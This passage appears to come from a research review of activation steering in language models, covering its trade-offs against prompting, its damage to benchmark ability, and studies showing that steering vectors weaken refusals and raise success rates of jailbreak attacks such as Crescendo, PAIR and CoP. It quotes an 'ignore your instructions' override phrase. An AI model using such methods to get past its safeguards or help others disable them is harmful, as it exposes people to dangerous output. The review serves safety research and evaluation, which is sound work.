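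### Would a written instruction work as well?

Anyone who can steer a model can also write it an instruction, which usually takes less effort. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of the two methods. It tested how well each got Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to work hundreds of concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. A judging model gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, relevance and fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three. Points of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any zero makes the final score zero, so a steering vector can't score well by forcing the concept into nonsense.

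Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering methods, only the team's own trained vector came close to them. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than a plain difference of averages. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since shown in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly because of how the features were selected and labelled. With better selection and labelling, the features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

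Prompting has mostly kept its lead in 2026. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using targets at three levels of detail, such as enthusiasm (broad), celebratory emphasis (narrower) and the word "hooray" (exact). The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-9B, again as a harmonic mean, but on a scale from 0 to 4.

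| Target | No steering | Difference of averages | Trained vector | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.19 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 2.96 |
| Narrower | 1.18 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| Exact | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.92 | 3.12 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for broad traits, but did worse than prompting as the target became more specific. Refusal is probably closer to a broad trait than to an exact wording, which may be why steering vectors work fairly well for it. A rule such as "discuss medicines but never give doses for children" would be much harder to produce by steering.

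Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting by copying what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to set the steering strength for each token, based on its activation, so that steering reproduces the effect of a written instruction. Their method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and in personality tests. But *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), which also tries to combine steering and prompting, treats prompting as a strong baseline that often controls the model with less damage to the text.

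These comparisons concern style, personality and everyday concepts, and none involves an attacker. *Assistants That Assist Consistently* argues that changing a model's internal state may protect it better than a system prompt, which determined users can get round. This is plausible because a user cannot turn off a vector by writing "ignore your instructions", although the user's words do change the activations that the vector acts on.

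Neither Lu and colleagues nor the AdaSteer team compared their method with a plain safety prompt. In the capping experiment, the harmful persona was the system prompt, where a developer would normally put safety instructions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well capping would work in a public chatbot whose users cannot change that prompt.

### Attackers, larger models and agents

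Both studies used attacks from existing collections or standard tools. Zhao and colleagues call AdaSteer an adaptive defence because it adjusts to each request, but they did not test it against attackers who adapted to it. Other researchers have since defeated it. Someone who knew about activation capping could look for a persona that stays above the floor and still gives harmful answers. The angel and demon personas suggest this might be possible, since position on the axis only partly predicts harm.

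It is also unclear how well steering works on larger models. AdaSteer worked on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, which failed to refuse 20%, 8% and 6% of attacks respectively, but the researchers did not test it above 30 billion. Capping worked on a model with 70 billion. Neither study included a frontier model. Lu and colleagues also left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They ran Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off.

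Neither team tested agents, which use tools and can cause harm through their actions as well as their words. CounterSteer addresses one part of this problem by using steering to defend agents against instructions hidden in material they read. Drift during long sessions is another part. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, but *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions with agents. The effect extended across a panel of 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, and shortening the session's history did not reliably reset it.

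A single "anchor" inserted into the session largely restored the assistant's usual manner in these models. On a separate test of whether agents kept to a required output format, it worked no better than a placebo with the same structure. The drift *ContextEcho* measured was mainly in the models' tone and self-descriptions, so it is still unknown whether drift also makes agents take more harmful actions and whether capping would prevent them.

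## What does activation steering cost in fluency and ability?

The measured loss of fluency and ability from activation steering ranges from none to almost all of a model's arithmetic ability. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found most of that range in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* by turning up a single feature to different strengths.

### Turning up a refusal feature

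They steered Phi-3 Mini, an open-weight Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, and found the feature as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the sixth of the model's 32 layers. It rewrites each activation as 32 active features out of a possible 24,576.
2. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal.
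3. They fixed each feature in turn at a value of 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that includes many disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from 58% to 97%.

To fix a feature, the software gives it the same value at every token, whatever its natural value. The software then converts the edited features back into an activation, which it passes to the next layer. O'Brien and colleagues chose a value of 10 as a compromise and 12 for maximum safety, and compared both with a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to refuse repeated attempts to get around its rules.

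The table includes Crescendo, an attack in which another language model starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful request in up to ten turns, backtracking whenever the target refuses. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% | 70% |
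| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% | 18% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 22% | 36% | 46% | 55% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 56% | 43% | 33% | 29% |
| MMLU | 69% | 59% | 36% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 60% | 54% | 67% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 70% | 36% | 84% |

The last increase in the refusal feature's value, from 10 to 12, had by far the worst tradeoff. It added 5 percentage points to refusals of unsafe prompts, but it also added 28 points to refusals of safe ones and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so at 12 the model was already close to chance. Fixing a second refusal feature at 12 as well lowered its MMLU score to 26%.

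The system prompt barely reduced ability, and in this table it also stopped the most Crescendo attacks. The Crescendo result is unreliable, because in a separate run with a system prompt and no steering, the refusal rates were identical but Crescendo succeeded 71% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The averages also combine topics with very different results. Attacks seeking Molotov cocktail instructions succeeded 45% of the time with the feature at 12 and 97% with the system prompt, while attacks seeking malware succeeded 40% of the time with the feature at 12 and 8% with the system prompt.

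Weaker steering was enough to stop some attacks. With two refusal features fixed at 6, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 3%, while scores dropped 7 points on MMLU and 1 point on GSM8K. However, the researchers had generated those attack strings against the unsteered model. PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt, still succeeded 82% of the time with feature 22373 at 6, compared with 91% without steering. Reducing PAIR's success rate to 10% required a value of 12, which halved the MMLU score. Weaker steering may therefore protect mainly against attackers who don't adapt to it.

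### Wrong answers, not refusals

O'Brien and colleagues found that their steered model, which refuses too much, did not refuse any questions in the benchmarks but answered them wrongly. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly. Scores fell in all the main subject groups, including mathematics, and the largest drop was 54 points in high-school world history.

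Amplifying a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about philosophy also damaged the model's performance, and some scores fell further than they had with the refusal feature. When a user asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model said Alan Turing was their creator.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trade-off, and its arithmetic performance collapsed suddenly. The table shows the effect of fixing one of its refusal features at increasing values. The values are on a different scale from Phi-3 Mini's because the features come from a different autoencoder.

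| Value | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 3% | 68% | 79% |
| 1 | 68% | 5% | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 77% | 8% | 63% | 77% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 12% | 59% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 16% | 53% | 7% |
| 4 | 84% | 25% | 40% | 0.4% |

A value of 1 did no visible harm but produced only a third of the available gain in refusals. Raising the value from 2.5 to 3 made the model refuse 2% more of the unsafe prompts, but it also lost almost all of its remaining arithmetic ability. A developer who tested only MMLU would have seen a moderate decline and missed the loss of arithmetic.

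A month before this work appeared, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described a similar safe range in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering any of the features at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU scores. Beyond that range, scores fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable.

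Even within the safe range, the features affected more than their labels implied. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 4%. But two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of bias in the test without much loss of ability. Anthropic measured these effects with multiple-choice questions.

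### What causes the damage?

Fixing a feature at 12 changes several things in the model at once, and any of them could lower its scores.

The autoencoder makes an imperfect copy of each activation, which could cause some of the damage. O'Brien and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini on these copies without steering it. Its MMLU score fell by 2 points and its GSM8K score rose by 3, so reconstruction error explains very little of the damage.

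Another possibility is that the feature has other functions besides refusal. To test how often it is naturally active, the researchers multiplied its value instead of setting it to a constant. If the feature were inactive during exam questions, this would have no effect, since any multiple of zero is zero. Multiplying by 100 hardly changed the scores, but multiplying by 500 cut MMLU from 69% to 2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have mostly stopped giving valid answers. The feature is therefore slightly active on questions with nothing to refuse. It may serve a useful function there, or its activity may be noise that becomes a large edit when multiplied by 500.

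A large edit might also produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Why Steering Works*. They paired sensible answers that expressed opposite attitudes and measured usefulness by each pair's combined probability. Usefulness was highest near a steering strength of zero and fell as the strength grew in either direction. They derived a curve from the assumption that activations become harder for the model to use as they move away from their normal region, and it fitted the results closely. The fit is weak evidence for this explanation because most others also predict that stronger steering does more harm.

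Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested steering that keeps each activation at its original length and changes only its direction, which might help if unusual activations are the problem. Across seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights, restoring the original length after adding a vector made little difference to the results. With strong steering that turned every activation to the same angle, keeping the length fixed was worse than letting it grow. Making the activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed results on the target behaviour by at most 2.5 percentage points.

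They propose that keeping an activation's length fixed leaves less room for the other information it encodes. Suppose an activation has length 5, with a component of 1 along the steering direction and 4.9 in all other directions combined. An engineer wants the steering component to be 70% of the total length. If the length must stay at 5, the steering component rises to 3.5 and the rest shrinks to 3.6, a loss of about a quarter. If the engineer simply adds to the steering component, it rises to 4.8, the rest stays at 4.9 and the total length grows to 6.9. The activation then has a more unusual length but keeps all its other information. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the measurements show that an activation's length alone doesn't determine how much damage steering causes.

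Steering usually applies the edit at every token, so small errors may build up as the model generates from its own altered text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers a random subset of tokens, attributes part of the loss of fluency to this build-up. The paper also reports that restoring each activation's length and limiting its component along the steering vector cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by a factor of three. Both safeguards limit the size of each edit, so this result shows that size matters but is little evidence about the effect of repeated edits. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) offers a cleaner test because it holds the share of steered tokens constant and varies only which tokens are steered. Choosing tokens by their activations preserved fluency better than the other selection rules it compared, so the damage depends partly on which tokens are steered.

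Reconstruction error is the only one of these explanations that has been largely ruled out for Phi-3 Mini. Either a feature with several functions or an edit that is too large would produce O'Brien and colleagues' results. Researchers could distinguish the two by pushing the model equally far in random directions. If its scores fell just as much, the size of the edit would be the more likely cause.

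### Vectors made from too few examples

A steering vector can also do damage because it contains more than the intended behaviour. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tested how vectors made from different numbers of contrasting pairs affect MMLU scores in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The table shows the percentage change from the unsteered score at a steering strength of 2.

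| Pairs used | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31% | −60% |
| 2 | −9% | −32% |
| 3 | −5% | −17% |
| 5 | +3% | −9% |
| 21 | +2% | −14% |
| 55 | +3% | −7% |
| 89 | +4% | −8% |

Most of the improvement came from the first five pairs. This fits the earlier point that averaging cancels accidental differences between the texts. The small gains on the 8-billion-parameter model are probably noise, since Hao and colleagues used only MMLU's short development set.

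The paper concludes that larger models resist damage better, but the MMLU results in this table show the opposite. The conclusion is based on a different test, in which a judging model rated the coherence of written answers and the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model deteriorated faster as steering strength increased. The MMLU result may partly reflect the choice of strength, because a value of 2 is not necessarily an equally large edit in both models.

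Hao and colleagues also tested whether the vectors work outside the kind of text used to make them. The vectors came from multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On new questions from the same collection, the vectors had the intended effect at strengths of up to about 2 on the smaller model and 6 on the larger. The researchers then used another language model to help write 540 questions meant to resemble real user requests. On these, steering made no obvious difference to the target behaviours, but coherence still fell as the strength rose.

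Hao and colleagues found that steering the 8-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity on almost every topic, even at a strength of 1. They measured perplexity on the unsteered model's own answers, so part of the rise occurs because steering changes what the model would say.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Trying every candidate feature at several strengths is slow. Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026) tested whether quick measurements could predict which features would cause side effects. It used 300 sparse autoencoder features from each of four models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

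Duan added each feature's direction to the last token of many different texts and recorded two things:

- **Stability** is how similarly the feature changes the logits in different texts. It is the average cosine similarity between the change in each text and the mean change.
- **Collateral spread** is how many other features in a later layer move by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the logits.

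Duan then used a simple regression to predict these results from properties that can be measured without steering, including how closely the feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly its direction would affect the output scores if applied directly to those scores. On features not used to fit the regression, rank correlations between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of the stability measure, and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of other features disturbed.

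The forecasts helped in picking features, but the benefit varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the features with the best forecasts had 26% less collateral spread than those with the worst, but were no more stable. On Pythia-70M, they were more stable but did not clearly have less spread. On GPT-2-small, they did better on both measures, while on Gemma-2-2B they had only 4% less spread.

The most informative property also changed from model to model, so an engineer would have to steer a few hundred features of each new model to fit the regression before using it to screen the rest. Because Duan measured disturbance inside the model, it is not yet known whether features predicted to cause less disturbance also do less harm to arithmetic or fluency. The method could shorten a list of candidates, but engineers would still have to test each remaining one in the usual way.

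### Why do some studies find almost no cost?

Activation capping did not measurably reduce overall performance in Lu and colleagues' tests, and one of Goyal and Daumé's methods left MMLU scores unchanged. These results don't contradict O'Brien and colleagues', because the experiments differed in almost every respect. The table compares GSM8K results from three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Edit | Layers | How the researchers chose the strength | Change in GSM8K |
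|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion weights) | Fix a feature at 12 | 6 of 32 | To maximise refusals | −47 points |
| Raj, four models with 7 or 8 billion weights | Add a vector | Mostly middle layers | Largest effect with at most 3 points lost on three other tests | −10 points |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B | Raise low components to a floor | 46 to 53 of 64 | Best trade-off between harmful answers and test scores | +2 points |

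The type of edit probably explains much of the difference. Fixing a feature at 12 forces a high value onto every token, including the many where the feature would normally be zero. Capping leaves many activations unchanged and usually moves the others only slightly. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a direction had little effect on other abilities. The size of that edit is also limited, because it can only remove what is already there.

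Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because activation vectors are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. This relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in the model's prediction error on ordinary text. If researchers reported it, readers could tell much more easily whether a method has mild side effects or was just applied weakly.

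The choice of layer may also affect how much damage steering does. An edit at layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini passes through 26 more layers, so it has more chances to interfere with other computations than a later edit. But O'Brien and colleagues reported steering only at layer 6, and Raj chose each layer by its effect on behaviour before measuring any loss of ability, so neither experiment shows how much the layer matters.

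The choice of tests can also hide a loss of fluency or ability. Raj showed this with Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, Raj looked for the strongest steering that kept losses within a set limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text). He then checked the chosen settings on new questions.

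With a limit of 1 percentage point on losses in the three protected tests, the best permitted setting was no steering in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, only nine both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed. Yet those 3-point settings lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 10 points and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. Reporting only the three protected tests would have made the side effects look small. The GSM8K estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

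Written arithmetic may be more sensitive because the model has to get a long series of tokens right. If steering added a 1% chance of ruining the answer at each token, a one-letter answer would be unharmed 99% of the time and a 100-token solution only 37% of the time. Some faults, such as failing to stop, can't show up in a one-letter answer. When Raj had the steered models write freely, some of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were cut off at the 4,096-token limit.

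## Does steering one behaviour weaken other safeguards?

Steering can make a model easier to jailbreak even when the model keeps its fluency and exam scores. Goyal and Daumé found this when they steered models to reduce over-refusal. They tried five methods on four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations.

### Fewer false refusals, more jailbreaks

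Four of the five methods add a vector at one layer and one token position:

- a plain difference of averages
- the weights of a linear probe
- a vector trained to make good answers more likely
- ReFT-r1, which combines that training with a probe

Partial orthogonalisation estimates one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones. It subtracts part of their overlap from the false-refusal direction, then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations.

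Goyal and Daumé tried to preserve justified refusals. For the four methods that add a vector, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of wanted behaviour. They also chose the steering strength at which the model answered many more harmless questions that sound dangerous than harmful ones.

They then measured safety with two tests, both judged by Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content. One test used plain harmful requests. The other put each of 25 jailbreak prompts from a public collection before each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 attempts. Each cell in the table shows the score without steering, then the range of changes across the five methods.

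| Model | Harmless questions answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

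The paper describes the loss on Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55%, which is relative to its starting score of 0.55. The absolute drop was 0.19 to 0.30. The starting score also matters when comparing models, because Llama-3.2-3B's worst score after steering (0.77) was still well above Llama-3.1-8B's score before steering.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. MMLU, GSM8K and fluency showed no statistically clear decline, except with the trained vector on Qwen, which worsened all three and cut MMLU from 0.62 to 0.33. Safety on plain harmful requests also held up in most cases.

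Including refusals of harmful requests among the wanted examples did little to prevent the loss of safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of averages lowered safety under jailbreaks by 0.28 with or without these refusals. They reduced the trained vector's loss from 0.32 to 0.19, but also removed most of its benefit. On OR-Bench, a harder set of harmless questions, the trained vector raised the share of questions the model answered by 0.32 without the refusals, but lowered it by 0.21 with them.

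Goyal and Daumé conclude that the methods that reduce over-refusal most also tend to lose the most safety under jailbreaks. Partial orthogonalisation only partly fits this pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of OR-Bench questions answered from 0.43 to 1.00, while safety fell by 0.25. The linear probe raised the share by only 0.32, and safety fell by 0.30. The choice of method therefore affects how much safety a developer gives up, but all five methods lost some.

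A similar problem appeared when, instead of steering for refusal, they steered models to rely on a supplied document even when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. All the methods achieved this, and the models still answered about as well as before when they had no document. But the steered models also relied on irrelevant documents. For example, if a question asked who won a basketball championship in 1994, a document about the 1996 winner could mislead them. With such distractors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25, and Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 0.25 to almost zero with the worst method.

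### Vectors made from harmless data

Steering against over-refusal targets refusal directly, so some loss of safety is not very surprising. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors that a company might use simply to make its model more useful. In the paper's scenario, the company controls the steering and attackers can only send messages to the model.

The researchers made two vectors. For the compliance vector, they paired 100 harmless instructions with both the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then used the principal component that separated the two. For the JSON vector, they compared activations on 400 prompts with and without a request to answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

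The next table lists the intended gains alongside the attack success rates on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the CoP attack, a language model combines several persuasion tactics and revises its prompt based on the target's answers. The attack ran against the steered model itself, so it could adjust to the steering.

| Model and vector | Intended gain | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, CoP attack |
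|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94% |
| Llama-2-7B, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 89% |
| Llama-3-8B, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81% |
| Llama-3-8B, JSON | Valid JSON: 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 18% → 1% | 3% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |
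| Gemma-7B, JSON | Valid JSON: 69% → 81% | 3% → 15.5% | 71% → 90% |

Both vectors worked as intended, but both made every model less safe. The harm from compliance steering far outweighed the benefit on Llama-3-8B, where it prevented two refusals per 100 harmless requests and made the model answer about 36 more of every 100 harmful ones. Gemma had more room for improvement because it had refused 18% of harmless requests, but its rate of harmful answers still rose by 22 percentage points. The increases under the CoP attack look smaller partly because the attack already worked more than 70% of the time without steering.

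The compliance results depend partly on how Xiong and colleagues chose the steering strength. The direction came from harmless data, but they chose the strength by testing Llama-3-8B for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on SorryBench, a set of harmful questions. A developer who never tested harmful questions might have chosen weaker steering.

The JSON vector does not have this problem. The researchers set its strength from the JSON examples and chose its layer by how often the output was valid. It is therefore better evidence that a vector unrelated to safety can weaken refusals. However, the researchers compared the steered models with unsteered ones, so the result doesn't show whether a written request for JSON would have weakened refusals as much.

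The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. On SorryBench, compliance steering reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge, and from 86% to 30% according to another. With the JSON vector, the second judge recorded drops of only 3 to 5 percentage points across the three models. Both judges' scores show that safety got worse, but a developer could not get a precise estimate from either.

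These are old models, but the compliance vector also affected GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The CoP attack's success rate rose from 62% to 84% on 50 harmful requests. Without an attack, harmful answers rose from 0% to 6%, or only three requests. The paper's introduction gives success rates of nearly 99%, but the highest figure in its tables is 94%.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch, testing the steered model with automated attacks before release and again whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. This seems sensible, since each of their vectors would have passed a test of only its intended purpose.

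### The safety margin

A simple model explains how a formatting vector could affect refusal. Suppose that a model refuses a request whenever the activation's component along the refusal direction is above some threshold. The request's safety margin is its distance above that threshold. Adding a steering vector changes the margin by

change in margin = length of the added vector × its cosine similarity with the refusal direction

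A formatting vector with a cosine similarity of −0.3 to the refusal direction would be about 107 degrees from it, which is not far from perpendicular. If a developer added this vector at a length of 10, every request's margin would fall by 3.

| Request | Margin before | Margin after | Response after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 2 | Refusal |
| Harmful request disguised by a jailbreak | 2 | −1 | Harmful answer |
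| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 1 | −2 | Helpful answer |

A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would see no change, even though the model now answers the disguised one. The last row shows why reducing over-refusal is risky. The harmless question and the disguised request both start near the threshold, so steering strong enough to make the model answer the first can easily make it answer the second too.

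Goyal and Daumé found evidence for this when they plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. The plot shows only the two main directions of variation, so the groups may be easier to separate in the full activation space.

Xiong and colleagues give the same explanation and support it with a two-dimensional map of activations from Llama-3-8B. The compliance vector moved 61% of harmful requests across the boundary to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58%. But the compliance vector led to almost twice as many harmful answers as the JSON vector, so the map is a poor guide to how much harm a vector does. The researchers describe the map as only illustrative.

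Steering may also weaken safety by changing how replies begin. Xiong and colleagues compared the token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. With the JSON vector, replies to harmful requests often opened with a JSON structure. As with the prefilling attacks described earlier, a model that doesn't start with a refusal is less likely to refuse later. A JSON vector could therefore weaken safety even if the model still represents the request as harmful. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of a smaller safety margin, and both may contribute.

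### Which vectors weaken refusal?

If the margin explanation is right, a vector that points away from the refusal direction should make jailbreaks easier, and one that points towards it should make them harder. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) on six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness.

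Each steered model received 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple attacks. One attack forbids apologies and other refusal phrases, and the other tells the model to start its answer with a set sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The paper gives these changes as percentages, but it calculates them by subtracting the unsteered rate from the steered one.

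The effect of steering on attack success was hard to predict from a trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally increased attack success, as one might guess, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced it.

A steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success much better. With the attack that sets the opening sentence, the two had correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15, but steering hardly changed this attack's success rate on that model, so there was little effect to predict.

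These correlations fit the margin explanation closely, but they don't prove that the refusal direction causes the whole effect. When Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, steering still changed attack success, but by less. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed component.

Steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points, but under attack it often raised the rate by more than 30 points for some traits. The margin explanation predicts this difference, because an attack leaves more requests close to the threshold.

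Li and colleagues also report that larger models are more sensitive to steering. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 0.1 drop in cosine similarity went with an extra 13 percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength at 7 billion weights, and 19 at 32 billion. But the average change across all the vectors and strengths was the same at 7 billion and 32 billion weights (13 points) and higher at 14 billion (21 points). Other factors matter too, since the figure for Llama-2-7B was less than a third of that for the Qwen model of the same size.

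A low cosine similarity is thus a useful warning sign, and an engineer can calculate it without running any attacks. But a value near zero does not show that a vector is safe, because even random directions can weaken refusal, according to earlier work that Xiong and colleagues cite.

### When steering strengthens refusal

Some of the vectors in the audit made jailbreaks harder, but they could also make models refuse more harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased these refusals, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. In the margin picture, a vector that raises every request's margin also pushes some harmless requests above the threshold.

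Ordinary tests can miss this damage. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for it in harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless "neighbours". Five neighbours kept the structure of the original prompt but asked for something innocent, and the other five reused its dangerous words in a harmless question.

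The table gives results for three ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal. The constant vector applies to every request, CAST applies its edit only when a request passes a test, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength to each request.

| Method | Harmful prompts and variants refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31% | 97% | 68.3% |
| Constant vector | 88% | 48% | 62.1% |
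| CAST | 82% | 71% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 89% | 65% | 62.5% |

CAST lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.07 percentage points, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 26 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the extra refusals.

AdaSteer did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where the same model answered 98% of harmless questions. Those questions came from general over-refusal tests, and the neighbours are harder because they imitate prompts that steering is supposed to block. Most users' experience may be closer to the 98% figure, but the 65% figure matters more to people who regularly ask legitimate questions about weapons or hacking.

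AdaSteer had the opposite effect on Mistral-7B. It reduced the share of neighbours not refused only from 99% to 96%, but lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, so a developer needs to run both.

### Effects on flattery, morality and politics

Steering can disturb behaviours other than refusal. Siu and colleagues built *SteeringSafety* to look for changes across nine areas, using 18 sets of test questions. These areas include refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. The researchers applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

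Their measure of effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The average covers the tests of the behaviour the researchers meant to change. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score.

Entanglement measures the typical size of the changes on all the other tests:

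entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If steering raises the score on one of three other tests by 0.10, lowers another by 0.10 and leaves the third unchanged, the average squared change is 0.0067, and entanglement, its square root, is about 0.08. Squaring keeps the increase and the decrease from cancelling out, so the measure is good at detecting change, but it counts an accidental improvement in the same way as damage.

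Siu and colleagues steered models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias and remove refusals. They included refusal removal because it shows how easily someone could disable a safeguard, and what else would change. It worked best, with two methods achieving more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen. Bias steering always achieved less than 20%, and results for hallucination varied widely. They left steering that adds refusals out of the benchmark because the models already refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, and earlier work had found that it can make models refuse everything.

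Reasoning scores changed the least, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed the most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. Testing only reasoning would therefore have missed most of the side effects.

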